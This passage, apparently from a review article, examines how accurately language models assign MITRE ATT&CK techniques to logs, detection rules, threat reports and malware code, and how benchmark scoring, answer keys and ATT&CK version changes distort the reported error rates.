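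These figures are more favorable than an analyst's experience would be if the explanation named only one technique. Lupinacci and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives one point for a right answer in first place, half a point for second place, and so on down to a fifth of a point for fifth place. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.51. Let *p* be the share of tests in which the right technique came first. The other hits, 0.666 − *p*, must have been between second and fifth place:

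- If all of them were second: *p* + (0.666 − *p*) / 2 = 0.51, so *p* is about 0.35.
- If all of them were fifth: *p* + (0.666 − *p*) / 5 = 0.51, so *p* is about 0.47.

The model's first choice was therefore wrong in more than half of the tests, and Claude Sonnet 5's was wrong in at least 9%.

Just over half of the simulated attacks failed, mostly because a program was missing or the user had too few permissions. The hit rate of gpt-oss-120b for the technique was similar for successful attacks (64.5%) and failed ones (68.5%), but its hit rate for the exact sub-technique fell from 60.4% to 31.1%. The first commands often show what an attacker is trying to do, but a model may need the later ones to identify the sub-technique.

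A correct technique label therefore doesn't show that the attack worked. If a password-dumping program fails because it lacks permission, credential dumping is still a reasonable label for the attempt, but it would be false to add in the explanation that the attacker obtained passwords.

Every recording contained an attack, so these tests can't measure how often a model assigns a technique to harmless activity. This matters for alerts because many are false alarms.

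### How RAM labels detection rules

Many organizations collect their logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. Its detection rules are stored searches that raise an alert when they find a match. If an analyst labels a rule with an ATT&CK technique, every alert from that rule can carry the label. This saves work, but any mistake in the label repeats each time the rule fires. Even a correct label describes only what the rule looks for, so a false alarm will carry the label of a technique that nobody used.

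Wudali and colleagues built RAM to label such rules in six steps:

1. A language model extracts the concrete details in the rule, such as file names, processes and addresses.
2. A model with access to web search looks up what they are.
3. A model uses the rule and the search results to write a description in plain English.
4. A model identifies the kind of log the rule reads, or a defensive measure it relates to, with the help of ATT&CK's own descriptions.
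5. A model searches ATT&CK and proposes up to 11 techniques.
6. A model compares each proposal with the description, writes its reasons and gives a confidence score. RAM drops proposals that score below 0.8.

One of the rules looks for a program called soaphound.exe with options such as "--certdump" and "--dnsdump". The name doesn't explain what the program does, but a web search shows that attackers use it to explore Active Directory, the Windows service that manages an organization's accounts and computers. RAM can then propose discovery techniques, including Domain Trust Discovery (T1482), one of the labels the rule's publisher assigned.

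Wudali and colleagues tested RAM on 360 rules from Splunk, a SIEM vendor that publishes its rules with ATT&CK labels. They compared it with GPT-4 Turbo alone and with three conventional classifiers, which learn from labeled examples and choose from a fixed list of answers. They calculated precision and recall for each rule, then averaged them.

| System | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
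| GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| BERT classifier | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| TTPxHunter classifier | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| CodeBERT classifier | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| RAM with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.75 |

RAM was the most accurate, but on average nearly half of the techniques it returned for a rule were not among Splunk's labels. Its accuracy depended heavily on the model it used. With Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, precision was 0.08 and recall 0.12.

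Most of RAM's gain in recall came from the web search. When Wudali and colleagues skipped both the search and the plain-English description, recall was 0.46. The description alone raised it to 0.54, and adding the search results raised it to 0.75. Some of the gain from the search may come from finding the answers, because Splunk's rules and their labels are public and a search for a rare name like soaphound.exe could lead to them. The test set was limited to rules that Splunk had created or modified since November 2024, but a model could have seen an older version of a modified rule in training.

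The final filter raised precision from 0.39 to 0.52 without lowering recall. But it can't catch every error, because it compares the model's reasons with a description that a model also wrote. If the description misstates what the rule does, a wrong technique can still match it.

One set of results also looks inconsistent. Wudali and colleagues report a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.29 when the system returns a single technique per rule. Average recall can't exceed average precision in that setting, because a correct answer gives a precision of 1 and a recall of at most 1, so their precision figures should be treated with some caution.

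The labels are imperfect too. One Splunk rule detects repeated account lockouts and is labeled only Valid Accounts (T1078). Wudali and colleagues argue that Brute Force (T1110) also fits, since guessing passwords locks accounts, but a model that named it would have scored lower on precision. Another rule concerns the email program Outlook. They say nobody could tell from its text that it detects phishing without knowing that it relates to CVE-2024-21378. A model given only this rule would have to guess what it detects.

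### Language models and conventional classifiers on network rules

Rules for network traffic can be harder to label because they describe patterns in data packets rather than what happened on the computer that received them. In *Labeling Network Intrusion Detection System (NIDS) Rules with MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2025), Daniel, Kaiser and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 973 rules for Snort, a widely used program that inspects network traffic. They also had the language models create three conventional classifiers for the same task. The classifiers had higher precision, recall and F1 than the language models did when labeling the rules directly.

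This is consistent with the Splunk results, in which all three conventional classifiers beat GPT-4 Turbo working alone and only the full RAM pipeline beat the classifiers. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on labeled rules also learns the labelers' habits, such as which of two overlapping techniques they prefer. A language model without such examples has to guess those preferences.

Classifiers need labeled examples, have to be retrained when ATT&CK changes, and don't explain their answers. Daniel and colleagues therefore suggest combining them with language models. Both comparisons used language models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether current models would still perform worse than a classifier.

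### Older results for log lines and tactics

Two frequently cited accuracy figures come from research on honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers. *Honeypot's Best Friend?* (Ozkok, Birinci and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ChatGPT evaluates honeypot logs. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypot research, reports that GPT-4 assigned techniques to those logs with 72.46% accuracy. It also reports over 90% accuracy for LogPrécis, a system by Boffa and colleagues that labels each command in an attacker's session.

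The two figures are not comparable, because LogPrécis assigns tactics and GPT-4 had to assign techniques, which are far more numerous. A system that recognizes that a command serves Discovery gets full credit at the tactic level, even if it can't tell whether the attacker was looking for accounts, files or other computers. LogPrécis is also a version of BERT trained further for this one task, whereas GPT-4 is a general model that followed written instructions.

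The few results on assigning tactics to detection rules vary widely. Daniel and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which conventional classifiers assigned 12 tactics to network rules with an F1 of about 0.9. Wudali and colleagues cite a BERT classifier by Mărmureanu and colleagues that chose among 14 tactics for Splunk rules, with a recall of only 0.72. The 2026 measurements on sandbox reports and kernel logs cover only techniques, so they don't show how often current models get the tactic wrong.

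Honeypot logs are also easier to label than most evidence in a SOC. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so the logs contain little ordinary work that a model could mistake for an attack. The attacks can be repetitive too. In one deployment that Bridges and colleagues describe, simple scanning scripts made up 99.2% of the activity. A system that has learned to label such scripts may do much worse on logs from an office computer, where the same command could come from an attacker or an administrator.

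## Why reported ATT&CK mapping error rates differ

Published F1 scores for assigning ATT&CK techniques run from about 0.2 to above 0.7, and a few tools report more than 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in the tests rather than in the models. A model may be given one sentence or forty reports, choose from 50 techniques or 211, and get full credit or none for a near miss. The list of correct labels may also be incomplete or out of date. Most of these tests use written threat reports, so their scores don't apply directly to sandbox reports, where three current models reached an F1 of about 0.7.

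### One answer, three scores

Suppose a threat report describes malware that runs PowerShell commands, adds a registry entry so that it starts at every login, and contacts its server over ordinary web traffic. The ATT&CK technique numbers in this hypothetical example are real.

| Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| T1059.001 (PowerShell) | T1059.003 (Windows Command Shell) |
| T1547.001 (Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder) | T1547.001 (Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder) |
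| T1071.001 (Web Protocols) | T1105 (Ingress Tool Transfer) |
| | T1036 (Masquerading) |

The easiest way to calculate F1 from these counts is to double the number of correct items, then divide by the number of items in the model's answer plus the number in the key. The model's answer has four items and the key has three, so the denominator is 7.

- Exact number: only T1547.001 matches, so F1 = 2 × 1 / 7 = 0.29.
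- Parent technique: T1059 now matches as well, so F1 = 2 × 2 / 7 = 0.57.
- Tactic: the key covers Execution, Persistence, and Command and Control. The model's answer covers the same tactics and adds Stealth, so F1 = 2 × 3 / 7 = 0.86.

The tactic score counts T1547 under Persistence only. ATT&CK also lists it under Privilege Escalation, and counting both tactics would raise F1 to 8/9, or 0.89.

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) lists the same numbers and names from version 15.1 of ATT&CK, though it includes only a sub-technique of Masquerading. The example assumes that version 20 changed only Masquerading's tactic, which was Defense Evasion until April 2026.

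An explanation can score 0.86 when graded by tactic even though three of its four techniques are wrong. Command and Control counts as correct because the model named Ingress Tool Transfer, which belongs to that tactic, but the report describes no file transfer. An analyst who relied on the answer would look for a downloaded file that may not exist.

A shorter list of candidate techniques also raises the score. If the list had omitted Masquerading, the model couldn't have named it, and F1 by parent technique would have been 4/6, or 0.67, even though the model would have read the report no more accurately.

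### Labeling one sentence at a time

The lowest scores come from tests on single sentences. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on real intrusions. The researchers labeled each sentence with every technique it described, and the models chose from a list of 211 techniques. Sub-techniques didn't count, so the matching rule was fairly lenient.

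DeepSeek-V2.5, the largest model, had the best F1, 0.22. Its precision was 0.21 and its recall 0.23, so about four in five of the techniques it named were wrong. These scores are micro-averages, which pool all the labels and so give common techniques more weight. When Ryan and colleagues calculated F1 for each technique separately and averaged the results, the best score was 0.15. Of the 114 techniques in their answer key, 27 appeared only once.

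No technique was present in 795 of the sentences (38%), so any technique a model named for them was an error. One such sentence said that the attackers had probably done something to evade detection rules based on command-line execution. Llama 3.1 70B labeled it Hijack Execution Flow, apparently because of the words "evade" and "execution".

Other sentences are hard to label without the rest of the report. In one, the attacker "staged" ransomware on each computer. The correct label was Ingress Tool Transfer, because the attacker was bringing a file in. Gemma 3 27B labeled the sentence Data Staged, which means gathering stolen data in one place before taking it out.

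Ryan and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the prompts, asking for step-by-step reasoning and making the output more random. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across the models. Only model size predicted F1, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

That correlation can be reproduced from the seven models' average scores, so it rests on seven data points. The models also come from different families, and size didn't always help. gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.02, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.09. The result is modest evidence that a larger model would do better, and it doesn't show how current closed models would perform.

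Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.32 when given the five most relevant technique descriptions for each sentence. Recall was 0.41, but precision was only 0.27, so nearly three quarters of its answers were still wrong. The earlier best F1 of 0.22 came from a different model that used step-by-step reasoning, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

The results for gpt-oss-120b depended heavily on the task. It scored at most 0.20 on these sentences, but its candidates included a correct answer in two thirds of the kernel-log tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, which did not penalize wrong candidates.

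### Whole reports and shorter lists

Several older tools report much higher scores, including 0.82 for TTPDrill and 0.97 for TTPXHunter. Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the older evaluations, which they say covered only the 50 most common techniques, used ATT&CK's own descriptions as training material, and scored whole reports.

Scoring whole reports is more forgiving because each technique counts only once per report. If six sentences mention PowerShell and the tool recognizes it in only one, its recall for PowerShell is 1/6 by sentence but 1 by report. This explanation is plausible, but Ryan and colleagues didn't run the older tools on their own sentences to test it.

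A short list of techniques doesn't guarantee a high score. In *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports*, Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 2 on six reports of fewer than 500 words each. They limited the answer key to the 50 most common techniques, but average F1 ranged from only 0.12 to 0.27. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result mainly shows that easier conditions can't make up for a weak model.

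Their matching rules also differed between systems. A language model's answer counted as correct if it had either the technique's name or its number right, while the classifier TRAM had to get both right. A language model could therefore get credit for the right number with a misleading name, as in the T1556.004 error described earlier.

Reported error rates can also depend on how researchers average their results. Llama 2 70B found 12 of the 46 techniques in the six reports, a recall of 0.26. Nguyen and colleagues calculated recall for each report and then averaged the six figures, which gave 0.43. The difference comes mostly from one report with 24 techniques, of which the model found two. That report contains more than half of all the techniques but has one sixth of the weight in the average.

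### Many reports on one campaign

A test can also pool everything that different authors wrote about the same attack. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, compared 29 extraction methods on 90 reports about three campaigns:

- SolarWinds, in which attackers hid malware in updates to a network-management program
- Log4j, the attacks that used the Log4Shell flaw
- XZ Utils, in which an attacker put a backdoor into a compression tool for Linux

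For each campaign, they combined the techniques that a method named across all the reports and compared them with the combined key. They left out reports that contained ATT&CK numbers because a method could have copied those numbers.

The highest F1 was 0.79 for SolarWinds but 0.55 for XZ Utils, although the methods and matching rule were the same. A score on one well-documented attack can therefore be a poor predictor of the score on another.

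Eight of the methods used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with various prompts and further training. Their median F1 rose from 0.48 in earlier tests on single reports to 0.60 on the campaigns, while the median for 15 conventional classifiers fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The single-report figures come from other datasets, so pooling may not be the only cause of either change. Pooling gives a method several chances to find each technique, but it also keeps wrong techniques from any report in the combined answer.

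Haque and colleagues found that one of the best language-model methods named 65 wrong techniques across the three campaigns. Of these, 38 (58%) shared a tactic with the most similar technique in the answer key. A test that scored only tactics would have counted many of them as correct.

The paper's conclusion gives a lower figure, with about a third of misclassifications falling within the same tactic, and Ryan and colleagues repeat it. In the detailed results, however, a third is the share of wrong techniques for SolarWinds (five of 15) that had official descriptions closely resembling that of a correct technique. The share of wrong techniques in the same tactic as a correct one was 40% for SolarWinds, 50% for XZ Utils and 79% for Log4j.

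F1 also weights every missed technique equally. Haque and colleagues therefore matched techniques to controls, the security measures that protect against them. They report that the best method missed about 10% of the techniques but 23% of the controls. This can happen because one technique may be the only reason to recommend several controls.

The size of that effect is uncertain. The 23% is eight of the 35 controls for SolarWinds, but the paper also gives a recall of 0.75 for that campaign at the point where further reports added little. If the final recall was close to 0.75, the method missed about 25% of techniques, roughly the same as the share of controls it missed.

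### When a wrong technique costs nothing

Some scores do not count wrong answers. In CTI-REALM, a benchmark by Chakraborty and colleagues, a model reads threat reports, queries a store of logs and writes a detection rule. Part of the score is for identifying the ATT&CK techniques. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, ran 26 models on 50 of the benchmark's tasks and found that this part of the score did not penalize wrong techniques.

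The benchmark uses the Jaccard index, which compares the set of techniques the model named (*A*) with the set in the key (*B*):

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of techniques in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A wrong technique normally increases the denominator and lowers the score. In the invented example, one technique is in both sets and six are in at least one, so J is 1/6, or 0.17.

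CTI-REALM's scoring program, however, searches the model's output only for technique numbers in the key. Set *A* then can't contain a wrong technique, so the denominator is always the size of the key and the index equals recall. The same example would score 1/3, or 0.33, and a model that listed the entire ATT&CK catalogue would get a perfect score.

Garg and colleagues instead scored the techniques that each model attached to its final detection rule in the Sigma format. Three LLM judges each decided three times whether a technique matched one in the answer key, and they could count a match even if the technique numbers differed. The new score includes precision, and a rule without any techniques gets zero.

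| Model | Original score | New precision | New recall | New F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Qwen3.8-27B tied for the highest original score, 0.30 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the new score it was 0.11 behind.

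Penalizing wrong techniques can only lower a score, so it can't explain why the GPT-5.6 models' scores rose. They rose partly because the judges accept related techniques, such as a sub-technique of the one in the answer key, while the original program required an exact match.

The original program also searched the models' reasoning for technique numbers. Only the three GPT-5.6 models and Grok-4.6 return their reasoning in encrypted form, so the program couldn't have found any there. These were also the only four models that gained more than 0.2. Encryption is probably only part of the explanation, because Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 return no reasoning text either, and their scores changed much less.

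The new scores depend on the judges, whose majority verdicts agreed on 89% of the techniques. All three judges were also among the models Garg and colleagues tested.

### When the answer key is incomplete

The CTI-REALM answer key lists only one technique for 38 of the 50 tasks, although an attack often involves more. Garg and colleagues therefore neither reward nor penalize a technique that the judges consider correct but the key omits. Scoring against most other answer keys counts such a technique as a model error.

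Saha and colleagues checked such mismatches by hand for a 2022 report on the hacking group Lyceum. The report ended with a table of eight techniques. They removed the table, gave GPT-4 the rest of the report and asked which techniques the text described. GPT-4 returned 11 technique numbers, only two of which were in the table. They then reread the report and judged two of the other nine to be valid and seven to be false.

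| Answer key | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published table (8 techniques) | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Table plus the two valid additions (10 techniques) | 4 of 11 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Correcting the answer key nearly doubles GPT-4's F1, but most of its answers remain wrong. The corrected recall may also be too high, because the review covered only techniques GPT-4 had named. Any technique missing from both GPT-4's answers and the table would still be missing from the key.

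The two kinds of mismatch differ in whether a passage supports the technique. One valid addition was T1547.001, which covers programs that start automatically at login. The report describes a file "written into the Startup folder in order to maintain persistence", so the table should have included the technique.

Remote System Discovery (T1018), by contrast, was a model error. When Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4 to justify the mapping, the response was that the report didn't specifically mention the technique but that many backdoors scan networks. That general point about malware doesn't support the claim about this attack.

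The matching rule probably affected the error rate here as well. Four of GPT-4's 11 answers were sub-techniques, but the table contained none, so all four would have counted as wrong under exact matching.

ATT&CK's own records have similar gaps. The Lyceum record lists the same eight techniques as the report's table, which suggests that the contributor copied them from there. Saha and colleagues also searched 920 reports that ATT&CK cites for explicit technique numbers. They found 470 different techniques in reports on 63 groups, whereas ATT&CK linked only 451 to all 152 groups in its catalogue. A researcher who uses those links as an answer key will therefore sometimes mark a correct answer wrong.

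In other cases, more than one answer is reasonable. Saha and colleagues point out that malware hidden in a device's firmware could fit Rootkit (T1014), System Firmware (T1542.001), or the separate Rootkit entry for industrial equipment (T0851). If an answer key lists only one of these, the choice reflects its author's preference, and a model that chooses another hasn't necessarily misread the evidence.

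### How far people and LLM judges agree

Researchers usually check an answer key by having two people label the same material. They often report Cohen's kappa, which measures the two people's agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the sentence study by Ryan and colleagues, the average kappa was 0.68, and it was 0.7 or lower for 49 of the 114 techniques. Some of the models' apparent errors on those 49 techniques may be disagreements that two experts would also have.

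Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, tested both people and LLM judges. They described 150 threat reports in the STIX format and made 1,273 links between the behavior in the reports and ATT&CK techniques. Two researchers then reviewed the 147 links in 25 of the reports and rated each as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

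The reviewers gave the same rating to 132 of the 147 links, or 90%. Kappa was only 0.67, because they rated most links as supported and would often have agreed by chance. After discussing their disagreements, they dropped nine links and changed 25, together 23.1% of the sample. At the same rate, about 260 more links in the other 125 reports would need to be dropped or changed, though a change need not mean that the technique was wrong.

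Four open-weight models then rated the original links, and Das and colleagues compared their ratings with the settled ones. Kappa was 0.66 for both qwen3:14b and gpt-oss:20b, 0.70 for gemma4:31b and 0.80 for qwen3.6:27b. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human reviewers' kappa, although the best model's is higher. The human figure measures agreement between two people before they talked, while the models' figures measure each model's agreement with the answer those people later settled on.

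Rating a proposed technique may also be much easier than finding one. As a judge, gpt-oss:20b gave ratings that matched the settled ratings fairly well, but it found almost none of the techniques in the sentence study. Its score there was so low that a technical problem may have contributed.

The judges also had a narrow task, which was to decide whether a technique fit its official definition. A separate question covered whether the report supported the behavior. The four judges wrongly rejected between 2.9% and 7.2% of the corrected links. That sample contained no unsupported links, so it can't show how many the judges would have caught.

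### Keys written for an older version of ATT&CK

Older answer keys still contain the tactic Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, raising the number of tactics from 14 to 15. The split affects tests differently depending on whether they compare tactic names or ID numbers.

According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, Stealth kept Defense Evasion's number, TA0005, and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. Suppose an older answer key labels a disguised file as Defense Evasion (TA0005) and a model answers Stealth (TA0005). A grading program marks this answer wrong if it compares names, but right if it compares numbers. If the attacker instead switched off the antivirus program, the current answer is Defense Impairment (TA0112), and the grading program marks it wrong against the old key either way.

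Replacing the old tactic's name throughout an answer key won't solve the problem, because that tactic covered the behavior now split between two new ones. Some techniques also belong to both new tactics, as Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains. Someone therefore has to look at what the attacker did in each case.

Technique numbers also changed. MITRE merged some sub-techniques of T1562 (Impair Defenses) into T1685, and Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells users to update rules labeled T1562. The key by Ryan and colleagues uses version 17.1, and Impair Defenses accounts for 2.9% of its labels, or about 59 of 2,028. A model that gave the current numbers would lose credit for those labels. This does not affect Ryan and colleagues' own results, because their prompts contained the ATT&CK list from the same version.

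The reverse problem arises when a model learned ATT&CK before April 2026 and the answer key is newer, such as Das and colleagues' key, which uses version 19.1. The model may identify the behavior correctly but give a retired technique ID. That key is now out of date too. MITRE's notes for version 20 announce new techniques that focus on AI or use it, and a model that correctly named one of them would be marked wrong under any earlier key.

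## Imagined behavior in explanations of malware code

A technique label is correct only if the program behaves the way the label describes. When the evidence is code, the model has to infer the program's behavior by reading the code, and it can describe something the code doesn't do.

Morales and colleagues found that models also report addresses that are not in the code, but searching the code exposes those. Imagined behavior is harder to catch because the code may contain every function the explanation mentions.

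### From a visible feature to a claimed behavior

How much a model has to infer depends on the form in which it receives the program.

| Input | What the model can read | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The author's own names, comments and logic | Whether the names and comments are honest |
| Decompiled code | Reconstructed logic and calls to system functions | The purpose of functions that have lost their names |
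| Assembly | Single machine instructions and constants | Which instructions form a known algorithm |
| Imported functions | Names of functions the program takes from system libraries | Whether it calls them, and with what data |
| Strings | Readable text in the file, such as web addresses | Whether the program uses the text |

Suppose a Windows program imports InternetOpenUrl, a function that requests data from a web address, and contains the string "update.example.com". An explanation could make four claims about this invented program, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

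1. The program imports a networking function. The import list shows this.
2. It can request data from update.example.com. The code has to pass that address to the function, in a part of the program that can run.
3. It downloads malware. Someone has to know what the server sends back.
4. It downloaded malware onto this computer. Only a record of the event can show this, such as a log or a sandbox report.

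The second claim describes a capability, and the fourth describes an observed action. A networking import shows that a program could communicate, not that it did. A model can misstate a capability as an observed action by changing "can download" to "downloaded".

A missing import doesn't prove that a program never uses the function. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes a sample of the Ramnit malware that locates system functions at runtime by comparing hashes of their names. Such a program can use functions that its import list doesn't mention.

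Some code never runs. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, traced function calls in 255 Android apps from the points where the system starts an app's code. They could reach about 650,000 of the 3.8 million functions, or roughly one in six. The true share may be higher, because their method can't follow code that an app loads while running. Even so, an explanation based on a randomly chosen function would often describe code that never runs.

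### Two audits of AsmRAG

AsmRAG is a research system that detects and explains malicious Windows programs. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the program into assembly and removes functions that resemble standard library code.
2. It compares each remaining function with a database of functions from known malware and harmless programs.
3. If enough functions resemble known malware, it calls the program malicious and assigns it to a malware family.
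4. It picks the function most typical of that family and finds its closest match in the database. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b receives both functions and explains what they have in common.

For the first audit, Karbab split the explanations of 500 malicious programs into 2,148 separate claims. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each claim against the assembly of both functions. It had to cite specific instructions before choosing a label, and it was not told which system had written the explanation.

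| Kind of claim | Claims | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (constants, registers, loops) | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural (program flow, use of system functions) | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioral (role in an attack, contact with the attacker) | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All, as reported | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

Behavioral claims made up a fifth of the total but about two thirds of the unsupported ones. Some named a protocol for contacting the attacker's server that the assembly didn't show. (The three rows add up to 2.3% unsupported rather than 2.6%, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the pattern.)

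The overall rate of 2.6% corresponds to about 56 claims. If each was in a different explanation, 11% of the explanations contained one.

The label "partly supported" covers claims that hold for the known malware but are only weakly visible in the suspect function. For an analyst, who wants to know about the suspect file, such claims may be unsupported. If both labels are counted, the share of doubtful claims rises to 8.9% overall and 18.4% for claims about behavior.

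Karbab checked the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, in two ways. The judge labeled all the claims three times, and Karbab used the majority label. The three runs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, but this shows only that the judge was consistent. A reverse engineer with 11 years of experience then labeled 200 of the claims. The engineer disagreed with the judge on 19 of them, including three that one labeled "supported" and the other "unsupported".

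Karbab reports a kappa of 0.81 for this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 disagreements. The judge rated about 91% of all claims as supported, so two raters would agree on most claims by chance. In a sample with the same mix of labels, 19 disagreements would give a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Such a sample would also contain only about five unsupported claims, too few to measure how reliably the judge detects them.

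The second audit used 120 explanations of programs whose source code was available. A script searched the source for every algorithm and constant that an explanation named. Of 527 such references, 11 (2.1%) had no basis in the source. Most of the 11 were too specific, as when an explanation called a custom hash function CRC-32, a standard checksum.

Karbab treats this figure as confirmation of the 2.6%, but the audits cover different claims. A script can search a source file for "CRC-32", but it can't check whether a function contacts an attacker's server, and claims of that kind had the most errors in the first audit. The search can also wrongly reject or accept a claim, because source code may implement an algorithm without naming it, or name one that it uses elsewhere.

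These rates may not carry over to a model that receives code alone. AsmRAG had already chosen the function to explain and supplied a similar one from a known family, whereas a model given a whole program has to find the relevant code first. The database also matched the test programs well, since the closest function came from the right family for 87% of malicious functions. The match may have been even closer in the second audit, because the database may have contained other compiled versions of the test programs, as it did when Karbab tested detection on them.

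Retrieval could also cause errors if the model attributes a feature of the known malware to the suspect file. Karbab didn't run the same model without the retrieved function, so the size and direction of retrieval's effect on errors are unknown. All 500 programs in the first audit were malicious, so the audit gives no error rate for explanations of harmless code.

### Python packages and the keyword account

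In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the source code of packages from PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install code. (This is a different study from the sentence test by Ryan, Noor and colleagues.) The models were GPT-4.1 and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters.

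Each model was prompted using five methods: giving a plain instruction, adding worked examples, requesting step-by-step reasoning, taking the most frequent of several answers, and having the model explore alternative lines of reasoning.

In the first task, the models decided whether a package was malicious. Their average F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, and most errors were false alarms. The test was small, with ten malicious files and 93 harmless ones.

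In the second task, the models had to name the behaviors in 370 malicious packages, choosing from 47 types. Ryan and colleagues call these types "indicators", meaning behaviors, not indicators of compromise. The F1 score was 0.48, weighted by how common each type was. It rose to 0.69 when a model only had to name the right broad category out of seven.

They sorted the responses by whether each contained right, missing and wrong behaviors:

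| Error category | Right | Missing | Wrong | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | some | some | some | 73.9% |
| Under-detection | some | some | none | 16.2% |
| Mismatch | none | all | some | 6.8% |
| Over-detection | all | none | some | 2.1% |
| Silent miss | none | all | none | 0.7% |
| Correct | all | none | none | 0.3% |

In total, 83% of responses named at least one behavior that was not in the answer key (the sum of the three rows with wrong behaviors). The table leaves out about 30% of the planned responses, which were lost to timeouts, formatting problems and other errors.

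Changing the prompt affected the kind of error more than the score. The plain instruction led to the most under-detection, while worked examples led to the most responses that got nothing right.

One of the most frequent wrong answers was Payload Dropper, the type for code that brings in another malicious program. The models gave this label wrongly 10,554 times, and its precision was 0.16. According to Ryan and colleagues, the models treat keywords such as requests.get, a common command that fetches data from the web, as signs of an attack without considering what the program fetches. They therefore label a script that downloads a safe program as a payload dropper.

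The models over-reported droppers, but the data don't show why. Every package in this task was malicious, and Ryan and colleagues neither count harmless downloads nor name a package that contains one. They inspected the mismatches and traced them to errors in the answer key, confusion between similar types, and behaviors the model had missed.

The models may have over-reported this type partly because the list has three similar ones, Binary Dropper, Script Dropper and Archive Dropper. A model that picks the wrong dropper has still recognized a malicious download. But confusion among droppers can't explain all of the over-reporting, because all four types belong to the category Network Operations and only 34% of the models' answers fell in the right category. Some of the remaining errors may involve data theft, which is a separate category although its code also uses the network.

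Errors in the answer key can also distort scores. For a package called secretinspector, the key listed a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The package's author had commented out that code, so it couldn't run. The model instead named a shell command that would run, but its answer was scored as a complete failure.

Other results don't fit the idea that keywords alone trigger the models' answers. Python code that loads a module by name usually contains a recognizable call such as importlib.import_module, yet the models missed this behavior 97% of the time. Code that turns off the check of a server's security certificate often contains the equally recognizable "verify=False", but the models missed it 98% of the time.

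The number of responses also makes the evidence look larger than it is, because each file appears in the results about 130 times, once for each usable combination of model, prompt and setting. The 4,021 true cases of Payload Dropper therefore come from about 30 files, and the certificate cases come from about seven.

In the first task, the models often called ordinary code malicious, which is consistent with the keyword account. But they gave only a verdict, so the results don't show what triggered it. Researchers could test the account directly by asking models to list the behaviors in harmless packages that download something, then replacing the familiar download command with an unfamiliar equivalent and asking again. If the models reported fewer droppers, keywords would be a likely cause.

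### Missing and disconnected evidence in Android apps

In their Android study, Zheng and colleagues looked at larger programs and at the evidence behind each claim. They tested seven models on 230 malicious apps and 25 harmless ones. The answer key came from 62 reports by security companies.

The apps were too large for a model to read whole, so each model summarized the reachable functions, taking into account the functions that called them or that they called. It then wrote its explanation from the summaries it had rated most sensitive, up to 300 of them. An error in a summary could carry through to the explanation.

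To compare explanations with expert reports, Zheng and colleagues reduced both to triplets of action, asset and target, such as "steal, credentials, financial app". The test had four tasks:

1. **Prioritizing functions.** They removed the 10% of summaries rated most sensitive and measured how far the evidence score fell.
2. **Attributing evidence.** The model had to find the right triplets and cite the functions that supported them.
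3. **Combining behavior.** It had to work out the app's behaviors, such as theft from bank accounts.
4. **Judging the app.** It had to dismiss harmless apps, confirm malicious ones and name the type of malware.

In the first task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dropped 12 percentage points, which suggests that it relied on the most sensitive functions. Llama 3.1 8B dropped only 1.4 points, but its score started so low that it could not have fallen much further. The table gives the main results for the other three tasks.

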